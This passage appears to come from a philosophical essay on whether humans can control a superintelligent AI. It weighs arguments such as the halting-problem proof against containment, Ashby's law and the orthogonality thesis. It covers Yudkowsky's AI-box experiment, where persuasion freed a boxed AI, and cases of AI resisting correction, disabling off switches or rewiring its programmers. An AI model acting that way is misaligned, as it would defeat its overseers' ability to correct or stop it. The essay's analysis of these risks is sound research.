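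It is less clear what it would mean for humanity to be in control, since humanity cannot give orders. Chin and colleagues point out that groups can pursue goals without a central decision-maker, as research communities do. In practice, humanity's control would have to consist of laws, markets and agreements between states. These could fail even if every company kept complete control of its own AI, for example if competition forced companies to hand over more decisions to AI than they wanted to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a loss of control *passive* if it comes from over-reliance on AI, and *active* if AI systems themselves undermine control.

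The difference between controllers matters for the exclusion thesis. If no human could control a superintelligence, no company or government could either, unless groups can do things that their members can't. Showing that one company can switch off its own servers is much weaker evidence that humans can control a superintelligence, because other companies have servers too.

### Full control and enough control

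Full controllability means that people can direct, correct and stop an AI in every situation. Control sufficient to prevent disaster is a much weaker requirement, since people need only be able to keep the AI away from certain outcomes. The closed-off cellar shows the difference. Its owner has no control over its temperature. Suppose the cellar starts 10 degrees warmer than the air outside, and damage begins when it is 30 degrees warmer. If the difference shrinks by a fifth every hour, there will never be any damage. If something fermenting in the cellar instead made the difference grow by 10% an hour, it would pass 30 degrees within twelve hours, and nothing the owner did upstairs could prevent it. Since the owner has no control in either case, the outcome depends on how the cellar's temperature changes when left alone. Engineers call a system *stabilisable* if inputs can settle every part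 of it that does not settle by itself.

People can also reduce the amount of control they need by changing an AI's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot safely deal with cyclists could still be under meaningful control on a road with separate lanes for cyclists. How much control people need also depends on the stakes. Liu and Xu would let an AI decide by itself in low-risk work such as data entry, but have humans make the final decision in surgery.

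Yampolskiy expects partial control to be insufficient in most cases, and says that where human existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". That claim is too strong as stated, since a lower chance of extinction is better than a higher one. But he has a point about failures that nobody can undo. If control has a 0.1% chance of failing in any given year, it has about a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. If people can recover from failures, this rate means one accident every thousand years on average. If they can't, they would need a far lower rate. Even a failure rate of zero would not amount to full control, because people could be permanently safe from an AI that still refused many of their orders.

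Few familiar examples of control would pass the full test. An airline pilot cannot make the aircraft hover, and stopping, which is usually safe in a car, is deadly in the air. Similarly, switching off an AI that runs a power grid could itself cause a disaster. The pilot still has enough control to reach a runway from almost any situation. Part of this control comes from deferring to a machine. In a split-second emergency, pilots by default follow a collision-avoidance system that reacts faster than they can, although they can override it. This is explicit control with a planned exception, and it makes the passengers safer.

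A parent has even less control in the full sense, because nobody can control what a toddler wants or make one fall asleep on request. But a parent can pick the child up at the kerb, and this is enough to prevent most disasters. It works because the parent is stronger, faster and better at predicting traffic. As the child grows, these advantages shrink, and parents rely more on having brought the child up well, which is closer to alignment than to control. The example shows that someone can have sufficient control without full control, but it is not very reassuring about AI because the parent is ahead of the child in nearly every respect.

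A large bank has some important advantages over its regulator. The bank's staff outnumber the regulator's and know far more about its business, and the regulator does not make any of its lending decisions. The regulator sets limits, inspects the accounts, imposes fines and can withdraw the bank's licence. This is far from full control. Whether it is enough depends on whether the regulator finds out about trouble in time, and the financial crisis of 2008 showed that it may not. Still, the regulator can control a party with greater expertise to the extent that the bank needs its licence and cannot falsify everything the regulator sees. A bank that could do without the licence, or could write the inspectors' reports for them, would escape this control even if it knew no more about finance than they did.

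## Arguments that a superior AI cannot be controlled

According to the exclusion thesis, people could not have even the kind of control over a superior AI that a regulator has over a bank. The arguments for it are based on the meaning of "superintelligent", a law about regulation, and theorems about what computers can compute. The theorems are the most secure of these, but they have little to do with whether the AI is superior to people.

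### Rudnick's argument from definition

Rudnick tries to prove that humans do not control a superintelligence in any possible world. The argument has ten steps:

1. Any superintelligent AI is by its nature more intelligent than every human.
2. Let *x* be a superintelligent AI.
3. Whoever solves the control problem can limit what *x* can do in some way.
4. So if humans solve it, at least one human can limit what *x* can do.
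5. Anyone who limits what *x* can do is at least as intelligent as *x*.
6. Suppose that humans have solved the control problem. Then, by step 4, some human has limited *x*.
7. By step 5, this human is at least as intelligent as *x*.
8. By step 1, *x* is then not superintelligent after all.
9. This contradicts step 2.
10. The supposition in step 6 is therefore false in every possible world, and humans cannot solve the control problem.

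The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It is very strong because step 3 requires only some limit, so it would mean that people could not restrict a superintelligence in even one respect. Rudnick thinks steps 1 and 5 are the ones that need defending.

Step 1 comes from the definition of superintelligence, and Rudnick counts speed alone as enough. An ordinary adult mind running 10,000 times as fast could spend a week of its own time on a chess move while its opponent had a minute. This example gives some reason to doubt step 5, because whoever runs the computer could slow the mind to ordinary speed without being a fast thinker. Rudnick could reply that the mind would have more than a year to prepare for every hour the operator spent deciding. That might well be enough time for the mind to prevent the slowdown, but the definition doesn't imply that it would be.

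Rudnick himself gives a counterexample to the general rule behind step 5. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* infects an ant and makes it bite into a leaf high up in a tree, where the fungus grows out of the ant's body and infects more ants. Researchers have found the fungus in the ants' muscles but not in their brains, which suggests that it moves the ant directly rather than changing what the ant wants. The fungus is less intelligent than the ant, but it controls the ant in a way that matters a great deal to the ant.

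For this reason, Rudnick restricts step 5 to superintelligence and doesn't claim that the less intelligent can never limit the more intelligent. The fungus is not a counterexample to step 5, because an ant is not superintelligent.

The restriction saves the premise, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Step 5 is equivalent to the claim that nothing less intelligent than a superintelligence can limit it. Humans are less intelligent than a superintelligence by definition, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt step 5 for the same reason. The general rule, which can be checked against ants, banks and chimpanzees, is false and so cannot give the premise independent support. There are no cases against which to check the restricted rule, because there is no superintelligence yet.

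Rudnick sees the difficulty and says nobody knows why superintelligence should be special. He suggests there may be a threshold, just as consciousness seems to appear in creatures with enough brain power. He also offers two pieces of support.

One argument relies on an experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, described in 2002. Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box, and could communicate with a human gatekeeper only by text. Each of the two gatekeepers he played against would get $10 for not letting him out, but both let him out. Rudnick infers that a superintelligence could escape too. The inference is reasonable, but Yudkowsky got out without being superintelligent. The experiment is evidence that a guard who can be persuaded is a weak safeguard against anyone, so it does little to show that limits start to depend on intelligence at some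 threshold.

The other argument is an analogy with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. The result of a fair game against it depends only on who is more intelligent at chess. Rudnick compares control to a fair game in which the whole world is the board and the laws of physics are the only rules. He concedes that a person might beat AlphaZero by cheating, for example by taking days over each move while AlphaZero has minutes, or by getting help from a more powerful computer. But neither would be cheating if the laws of physics were the only rules. People who run an AI have no reason to accept equal terms, since they can slow it down, pause it while they think, restart it from a saved copy and use other machines to watch it. The analogy therefore supports only the claim that people would lose on equal terms.

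Whether people could keep these advantages is a factual question. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), which recommends restricting what an AI controls and knows, considers an opposing view that would supply the premise Rudnick's argument needs. On this view, every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to critical powers, and a superintelligent agent will find it. This may be true of much of the software people use today. But it's a claim about how people build things, and they might be able to build some safeguards simple enough to have no such flaw. It therefore can't support a conclusion about every possible world.

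### Limits set before the AI is superior

The most natural objection to step 5 is that people could set the limits before the AI becomes superintelligent. They might build a "seed AI", which starts out no more intelligent than a human and then improves itself until it is superintelligent. If they gave it a goal at the start, it would have a reason to keep that goal. Yudkowsky and Bostrom give the example of Gandhi, who did not want to kill people and so would not have pressed a button that made him want to. Similarly, a chess program that could rewrite itself would not change its aim from winning to losing, because the change would make it less likely to win. If the goal lasted, people would have limited a superintelligence without being as intelligent as it is. Rudnick adds another possible counterexample: a superintelligence might consent to a limit.

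He replies by revising steps 3 and 5 to cover only "significant" limits. A limit is significant if it would not exist without human intervention and lasts as long as the AI does. The first condition excludes limits such as the speed of light, which stops any machine built on Earth from affecting the most distant parts of the universe. Without this condition, building a superintelligence on Earth would count as controlling it. The second condition is meant to exclude goals and consent. An AI can withdraw its consent at any time, and its goal might change if a cosmic ray altered a bit in its memory, just as a brain injury might have led even Gandhi to press the button.

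This reply replaces "lasts" with "is certain to last". Rudnick gives good reasons to think that people can't know how long a goal will survive, but the goal might survive as long as the AI does. It would then be a significant limit by his own definition, and people less intelligent than the AI would have set it. One possible case like this, however unlikely, refutes a claim of logical impossibility.

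But if Rudnick required certainty, intelligence would no longer make a difference. He thinks a "super-superintelligence" could control a superintelligence, but cosmic rays would hit its safeguards too. A limit also doesn't always have to last long. If people ran a superintelligence for an hour to answer one question and then deleted it, the limit would need to hold only for that hour.

If a limit depends on what the AI wants, people cannot enforce it once the AI wants something else. As Yudkowsky put it, "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." This is a reason not to mistake alignment for control, but it does not show that control is impossible.

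### Ashby's law of requisite variety

It is hard to define what makes one thing "at least as intelligent" as another. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), avoided the problem by counting how many different things a regulator can do. Yampolskiy cites Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, from the 1950s, as evidence that people could not control a superintelligence.

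Imagine a dial with eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. Every hour a disturbance knocks the pointer into one of them, and a keeper tries to return it to 0. This is easy if the keeper can turn the pointer back any number of places. But suppose the keeper can only leave it alone or turn it back four places. The keeper can leave it alone at positions 0 to 3 and turn it back from positions 4 to 7, so that it always ends up at one of four positions, 0 to 3. No policy leaves fewer possible outcomes. With eight possible disturbances and two responses, the keeper must use one response for at least four disturbances, and that response moves the pointer to a different final position from each starting position.

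If each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* outcomes. Having too little information has the same effect as having too few responses. A keeper who can make any turn, but learns only whether the pointer is in the upper or lower half of the dial, also cannot reduce the number of outcomes below four.

When the law is applied to AI, the disturbances are the things the AI might do and the responses are people's countermeasures. A superintelligence could presumably do far more things than people have countermeasures for, in which case they could not hold the outcome to exactly what they wanted. This is a good reason to doubt that people could have full control. But a regulator with few responses can still succeed in some conditions:

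- *Many outcomes are acceptable.* If position 7 is the only disaster, the keeper with two responses can always prevent it.
- *One response cancels many disturbances.* A spring that pulls the pointer back to 0 from anywhere does not turn different disturbances into different outcomes, so the law does not apply and a single response is enough. A working off switch is like the spring, because it has the same result whatever the AI was about to do. The fungus doesn't need many responses either, since its hold on the muscles overrides most of what the ant might do.
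- *There are few disturbances.* People could allow an AI to answer only yes or no, as Yampolskiy proposed in 2012. They would have to limit the number of answers too, since 20 of them can already form more than a million different messages.
- *Responses combine.* Three switches with two positions each have eight settings between them. People can also use machines that respond for them.

Each of these conditions could fail with a superior AI. An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off might disable the switch, whereas nothing that knocks a pointer around is trying to break the spring. Disabling the switch would be another disturbance, and people might have no response to it. Ashby's law does not determine whether they would have one, because it takes the lists of disturbances and responses as given.

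Yampolskiy also relies on a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that a regulator as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He infers that people would have to model a superintelligence to control it, and that they cannot do so. Rudnick discusses a similar claim by the historian George Dyson, that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently. But the theorem applies only to the simplest of the most successful regulators, and people could settle for a less successful one. A regulator also needs to model only what matters for its task. For example, someone keeping a pointer in position has to know where it is, but not what moved it or why.

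Ashby's remarks on thermostats and similar devices may be more worrying. A thermostat responds only to errors, so it can't prevent all of them. If it did, it would never receive the information it needs. This doesn't matter when a room is half a degree too cold. But people who correct an AI only after it misbehaves need to survive its first mistakes, and they can't rely on that if the AI is capable enough.

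### Why no program can detect every harmful program

The arguments from computability come with proofs. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can determine, for every program, whether running it would harm humans.

They start from the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Turing proved that no general method gets this right in every case. Some cases are easy, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. But a program that checks the whole numbers one by one for a counterexample to a conjecture stops only if there is one, so a general method would have to settle every conjecture that can be checked this way.

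The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a program, Harm, that takes any program and any input. It always finishes, and it correctly answers whether running that program on that input would harm humans.
2. Choose any program *T* and any input *I*.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where this cannot hurt anyone, and then carries out an action that does harm humans.
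4. HaltHarm gets to the harmful action only if *T* stops. So HaltHarm harms humans if *T* stops on *I*, and does not if *T* runs forever.
5. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether *T* stops on *I*.
6. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

To apply this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program a computer can run, takes the state of the world as its input, and has at least one harmful action available. A perfect containment system would let the AI run if and only if doing so would cause no harm. Such a system would have to include Harm, which cannot exist, so the system cannot exist either.

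The result is an instance of a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. According to Rice's theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no program can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. Whether a program is superintelligent also depends on how it behaves, so Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people may not even know when superintelligence has arrived.

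### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is never wrong, but not one whose only mistakes are rejecting harmless programs. Such a checker could easily stop HaltHarm by rejecting any program that contains the harmful action, though it would also reject some programs that would never reach that action.

A cautious test will always reject some safe programs, a limit stated in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026). Whether that is acceptable depends on the usefulness of the programs that pass, which computability theory cannot determine. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves say that in the best case people would have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but not zero.

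The same limits apply to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war, but people still use their phones. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. The doubt is reasonable, but it comes from what a superintelligence might be able to do, since the theorem applies equally to phone apps and superintelligence. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) notes that Rice's theorem applies to programs in any general-purpose language, including Python and JavaScript, which developers use to write AI agents today.

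A program can be unpredictable without being intelligent. In the "busy beaver" problem, mathematicians look for the simple computing machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. In 1989, two researchers found a machine with only five internal states that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Some of the other five-state machines were so hard to predict that it took until 2024 for an online collaboration to prove that none does better. People still had full control over all of these machines, because they could stop a simulation at any time.

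A more intelligent checker would face the same limit. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* also considers a checker with an "oracle", an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program will stop. Even this checker could not solve the halting problem for machines that have the same device. If the theorem showed that people cannot control a superintelligence, it would also show that two equally intelligent AIs cannot control each other, and that people cannot control their phones.

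The theorem is also about arbitrary programs, but people can choose to run only programs of a restricted kind. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI only from parts that have been proved aligned, using operations that preserve alignment. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, even though no checker could pick out every aligned system from among all programs. Type systems in programming languages already work somewhat like this. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) explains that they restrict how programmers can write a program so that a compiler can guarantee certain properties before the program runs.

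Melo and colleagues also describe a simpler method for neural networks that do a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. A second program could check each output as it appears and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The combined system is then certain to produce only outputs that the second program accepts, however intelligent the network is. Because such a network always stops, one could in principle test it on every input instead, but this is impractical, since inputs of just 100 bits would require about 10³⁰ tests.

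Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty is writing a judge that can recognise harm. A judge that considers one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many steps, so they would force the AI to stop after a limited number of steps. The AI's superiority matters here because people may be unable to tell whether a thousand-page plan from a superintelligence is safe, even though they can tell whether a number lies between 0 and 1. This problem is separate from the halting problem, since it would remain even if every program were certain to stop.

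Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted programs for a different reason. Engineers have used formal verification for tasks such as train scheduling, but people want superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. In their view, this would require a general-purpose language and the whole state of the world as input. But people can still prove things about particular programs written in a general-purpose language, such as one that prints "hello". Alfonseca and colleagues may be right that a system people can verify couldn't do enough of this work, but they are making a forecast that hasn't been proved.

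### Self-modifying AI

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that people can in principle check any single finite system, but the check may take far too long. Chess, for example, is finite, but no computer could go through all of its about 10⁴⁴ positions. A certificate for one system does not carry over to others, and no algorithm can certify a safety property for all possible finite configurations.

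Gumbau Mezquita's main concern is an AI that rewrites itself. He proves that even if the current version has been certified as safe, no algorithm can determine, in general, whether the next version will be. Rice's theorem applies because "still safe after the next change" is a property of how a program behaves. He argues that adding a second AI as a supervisor does not help, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would be just as hard to certify. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, and that such systems are narrow rather than general.

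This conclusion goes further than the proof. For example, an AI's first version might answer questions of one word, its second version questions of up to two words, and so on without end. Every version passes its answers through the same filter, which the AI cannot change. The AI never stops changing what it computes, but every version is safe if the filter works.

Gumbau Mezquita could reply that this AI is not general, since by "general" he means capable of unrestricted self-modification. But then it is unrestricted self-modification that people can't certify, not superiority. Humans cannot rewrite their own brains at will, so an AI would not obviously need this ability to surpass them. The ability might help it surpass humans sooner, which would give developers a motive to allow it.

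### "Disobey!" and five constraints

Yampolskiy has a short argument against explicit control, meaning that an AI carries out orders literally. Suppose a human gives the AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required. So there is at least one order that the AI cannot obey.

No agent can obey the order "Disobey!", including a soldier or a dog, and nobody concludes from this that soldiers are beyond control. Yampolskiy distinguishes the order from those that are merely impossible to carry out, such as drawing a four-sided triangle, because following "Disobey!" means breaking it. The distinction is correct but makes little difference to control. If the AI responds by stopping and reporting a contradiction, as its designers intended, people have lost no control. The paradox does refute full controllability if that means obeying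 every sentence phrased as an order.

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, combines this paradox with several other results. Haider defines complete control as being able to predict everything an AI will do and to make sure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. Five constraints are supposed to make this impossible:

- *Incompleteness.* Some orders, such as "Disobey this order", contradict themselves. Haider compares them to the statements that, as Kurt Gödel proved, a formal system can neither prove nor disprove.
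- *Indeterminacy.* Facts alone do not determine what one ought to do, and no set of rules captures all of morality. A self-driving car may have to choose between hitting pedestrians and endangering its passengers, and moral theories disagree about which is right.
- *Incorrigibility.* An AI may resist correction if this would interfere with its goal. Making it indifferent to being switched off is not enough, because it would then not accept even a tiny cost to keep the switch working. It might also build successors that have no switch.
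- *Unverifiability.* A consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that it is itself reliable. So an AI that acts only when it can prove that the results will be good could not fully vouch for a more powerful successor.
- *Incomputability.* This is the result of Alfonseca and colleagues.

Most of these constraints would be the same if the AI were no more intelligent than its makers. Contradictory orders and moral disagreement are problems for any agent, and the halting problem applies to any general-purpose program. Unverifiability does involve a comparison, but it is between formal systems, and it arises when a system has to verify one as strong as itself. Incorrigibility is different because, although an AI can have a reason to resist correction at any level of ability, whether it succeeds depends on what it can do that people can't prevent. This is the constraint the exclusion thesis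 needs most, and also the one that depends most on design, since it arises from the goals people give an AI.

Haider considers complete containment impossible and therefore recommends managing risk, for example by monitoring AI while it runs and having people intervene when it departs from expected behaviour. This recommendation would make little sense if the five constraints ruled out every useful form of control.

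### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy's main claim is that people cannot guarantee both control and safety. Humans who control an AI may give it malicious orders, and an AI that decides for itself is not under human control. Between these two extremes, people can gain some control only by giving up some safety, and vice versa.

Part of this case does not depend on AI being superior. Any tool that obeys its user, such as a kitchen knife, is dangerous in the hands of a malicious user. Yampolskiy also quotes a proof that people cannot control all AI everywhere, which is a serious problem. However safe a program is, a human could take it apart, remove the safeguards and distribute the result so widely that nobody could recall it.

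Yampolskiy's argument against delegating decisions to AI depends on the AI being superior. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. Yampolskiy objects that the wishes of such improved people would not be ours. He argues that a superintelligent adviser would by definition have better values than ours, and therefore different ones, since an adviser with the same values would not be very useful. This last step is a mistake. A doctor who wants exactly what the patient wants is still useful because the doctor knows more medicine. Similarly, an AI could be far superior in knowledge and planning and still aim at what people already want, as the orthogonality thesis suggests.

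Yampolskiy also thinks that researchers have the burden of proof backwards. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend years on it, and he found no rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes a solution for granted, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says that anyone who declares friendly AI impossible is making a claim about "every possible mind design", and a single counterexample would refute it.

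*Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the premises of a version of this argument that Yampolskiy presented on a podcast. He argues that controlling a superintelligence forever would require a "perpetual safety machine", which he compares to a perpetual motion machine. People would have to create the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, even though the AI kept modifying itself and might store parts of its code elsewhere. Nobody has ever managed this with complex software, and there is no second chance when human survival is at risk.

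The comparison is exaggerated, because software without bugs, unlike perpetual motion, would not break a law of physics. Not every bug is fatal either. If people keep the safeguards separate from the AI, only the safeguards must never fail, and they could be much simpler than the AI. The earlier point about irreversible failures still holds, but it would apply to any technology that could end humanity, intelligent or not.

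Yampolskiy restates his position in "Could We Control Superintelligent AI?", a chapter of *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli. According to the editors' summary, he concludes that truly powerful AI cannot be safely controlled, and that AI which people can safely control "cannot exceed human capabilities". This is a direct statement of the exclusion thesis. Taken literally, it is false, because a chess engine exceeds human ability at chess and people can safely control it, so the claim must be about capabilities overall. Turing's and Rice's theorems do not support a boundary at the human level, because their proofs don't involve human abilities and apply in the same way to an AI just below that level and to one just above it.

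## The argument that a fully superior AI would have to be controllable

Yampolskiy holds that AI which people can safely control cannot exceed human capabilities. According to the requirement thesis, by contrast, AI which people cannot control falls short of human capabilities, because humans can work well under someone else's direction. The argument below is a reconstruction.

### The premises

1. A fully superior AI is better than humans in every respect in which the two can be compared.
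2. Taking direction is one of these respects. People can work out what someone else wants, follow instructions, accept correction and stop when asked, and some people do this better than others.
3. An AI that people cannot direct, correct and stop is worse at taking direction than a good human assistant.
4. Such an AI is therefore worse than some humans in at least one respect, so it is not fully superior.
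5. People can therefore direct, correct and stop any fully superior AI.

Step 1 is a definition, and steps 4 and 5 follow from the first three. Step 2 is plausible. A post on the blog of Cambridge University Press points out that learning what others value takes intelligence, and says that autonomous systems with too little intelligence are the more immediate danger. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell comes closest to step 3. She has argued that a machine that badly misses the point of its instructions does not deserve to be called superhuman.

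Even if all the premises are true, they don't establish full controllability, because no human assistant meets that standard. Good assistants refuse to commit crimes, misunderstand some requests and occasionally quit. An AI that ignored one order in a million would not be fully controllable, but it would take direction better than anyone alive. *Position Paper* (2025) similarly argues that an AI aligned with everyone is no more realistic than a human aligned with everyone. So the argument could show at most that a fully superior AI takes direction better than the best human assistant. That might not be safe enough for an AI running a power grid, where a rare lapse could do far more damage than an assistant's usually does.

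### Being able to obey and being disposed to obey

The main problem is step 3, which moves from "people cannot stop this AI" to "this AI is bad at stopping when asked." People's lack of power over an AI does not show that the AI lacks an ability. A surgeon who goes on strike is as good at surgery as the day before. Similarly, an AI might understand every order and be able to carry it out better than any assistant, but refuse. It would have every ability listed in step 2, even though people could not control it.

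A rough test of whether someone has an ability is whether they would succeed if they tried. By this test, the AI that refuses orders still has the ability to obey them. Similarly, a chess grandmaster can lose to a child on purpose, probably more convincingly than a weaker player could, but this doesn't give the child any power to win.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, draws the same distinction for moral reasoning. A superintelligence might give the best answers to questions about what one ought to do, and write excellent papers on ethics, without having any motive to act on them. Dung finds some support for this in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers can train systems to be excellent at maximising almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some programs trained on video games learned to collect points by moving in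 circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

A defender of the requirement thesis could reply that dispositions count too. People do compare each other on reliability, and a brilliant cook who turns up one day in three is a bad employee. But people also compare each other on firmness. A good security guard does not open the door to a con artist, however reasonable the request sounds. If both traits count, a fully superior AI would have to comply more readily than the most obedient human and resist more stubbornly than the most independent one, even in response to the same order. Nothing could do both, so full superiority would be impossible. This has little to do with AI, since by the same standard no human could be fully superior to another.

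The defender might count only good dispositions, such as following reasonable orders and refusing terrible ones. A fully superior AI would then behave like a very good assistant. But the AI would decide which orders are reasonable, so people could direct it only as far as it agreed with them.

### The comparison with omnipotence

There is an old puzzle about whether an omnipotent being could make a stone too heavy for it to lift. Either answer implies a limit on its power, because it would be unable either to make such a stone or to lift one. In 1955, the philosopher J. L. Mackie raised a version closer to the present question, asking whether an omnipotent being could make things it could not afterwards control, or rules that would bind it. The requirement thesis has a similar structure, because it treats being under someone else's power as something a supremely capable agent must be able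 to do.

A common reply to the puzzle, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, is that omnipotence covers only what is possible without contradiction. Full superiority does not need this reply, since it means being better than humans, not being able to do everything. A person can build a crate too heavy for them to lift. An AI that is better at both building and lifting can build a heavier crate that it cannot lift, and still be better than people at lifting.

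A more useful reply comes from the eleventh-century theologian Anselm of Canterbury, who argued that being able to lie or become corrupt is a weakness, because it gives something else power over the one who has it. The word "able" is misleading in these cases. A fortress is "capturable" if an attacking army can capture it, and being capturable doesn't make the fortress better at anything. Similarly, "controllable" describes a power people have over an AI, so an AI that isn't controllable need not be missing an ability.

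Humans do have the related ability to put themselves under someone else's control. A gambler can ask a casino to turn them away in future, and Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. A fully superior AI would have to be at least as good at this, so it could give people an off switch that it could not disable. Being able to do this would not mean that it had done so or ever would.

### "It would know what we want"

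Mitchell made her version of the argument in a debate with Russell in February 2021. The motion described the pursuit of "true AI" as a major existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, according to *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), an announcement by CHAI, a research centre that Russell leads. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell thinks that a general-purpose AI that burned up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task people gave it would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman.

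Russell answered that a powerful AI could pursue either beneficial or harmful goals, and that it is very hard to write down what people mean by "good" as a single objective. This doesn't fully answer Mitchell's point that a truly intelligent machine wouldn't need people to write it down. According to the summary, the two were using "intelligent" differently. Russell meant the capacity to influence the future flexibly in the service of many goals, while Mitchell included something closer to being helpful or friendly. Her usage is a normal one, since many people would hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it pursued one rigid, short-sighted goal, even very effectively. They could still be afraid of that corporation, though. Similarly, people would be no safer if the machine that burned up the universe did not deserve the word "superhuman".

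The usual reply to Mitchell is that knowing what people want is different from caring about it. A con artist often knows exactly what the victim wants. In a note he later added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky denies that he ever expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values. He thought the difficulty would be getting it to *want* what people value.

The first half of Mitchell's claim has become easier to believe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that today's AI starts its training on a vast amount of human writing, so it needs to understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. The essay presents this as a possible reason for optimism about AI motivations, but grants that a system can know what the concepts mean without being motivated by them. The second half, about caring, still needs its own evidence.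 In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that better performance brings better alignment, and they think the orthogonality thesis counts against it.

Mitchell later gave a deeper reason for her view in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She writes that human intelligence is closely connected with goals, values, a sense of self and a social environment, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests it could be separated from them. She therefore doubts that people could simply insert goals into a generally intelligent AI, and thinks its goals would have to develop through its own social and cultural upbringing, as ours do.

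If this is right, a superintelligence that pursues an absurd goal with perfect efficiency is less plausible. But it does not support the requirement thesis. If an AI's goals developed through its upbringing, nobody would have chosen them, just as children grow up to want things that their parents did not plan. People might get on well with such an AI, but they would find it harder to direct than one whose goals they could set.

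### Accepting correction

Of the abilities in step 2, accepting correction seems the most closely tied to intelligence, since an agent that ignores its mistakes will make more of them. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) bases an argument on this. It describes an AI that is programmed to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a drip of the brain chemical dopamine. The programmers object that the AI's reasoning can go wrong, and that this plan is a perfect example. The scenario can continue only if the AI replies that it doesn't care.

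Loosemore thinks that no coherent superintelligence could give this reply, because it would know that it was fallible. For example, it would know that some of its concepts are unclear, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that it has to cut its searches short for lack of time. A system that knew this and still treated its conclusions as beyond question would contradict itself. He predicts that such a system would notice the contradiction and modify itself to become safe.

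A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replies that an AI can be willing to revise its beliefs without treating its goal as possibly mistaken. Suppose programmers wanted a chess program that lets children win, but accidentally built one that aims to win every game. The program could revise its assessment of any position. But the programmers' complaints would give it no reason to think that a particular move will lose. The complaints are evidence about what the programmers wanted, and the program's goal doesn't refer to that.

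The commenter's distinction seems right, and it also shows when Loosemore's argument would work. If the program's goal were to play as its programmers intended, their complaint would be excellent evidence that it was playing badly, and ignoring it would be stupid. But engineers would have to build that goal in, and Yudkowsky worries that they could get it slightly wrong. An AI that aims to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approve of whatever it does. Loosemore finds this odd, because an AI that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting should check before rewiring them. His reply is fair if checking takes priority over all the AI's other goals. But engineers would have to build in that priority too, and an AI without it could be just as intelligent.

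### An AI that reflects on its goals

A more careful argument connects the intelligence needed to escape control with the intelligence needed to think about goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from AI as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true if read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each.

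The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end, while the premise about losing control is about *general* intelligence, the kind humans have. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier has to find good ways to carry out an order, and the problem stays roughly the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Likewise, an adult playing chess with a young child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

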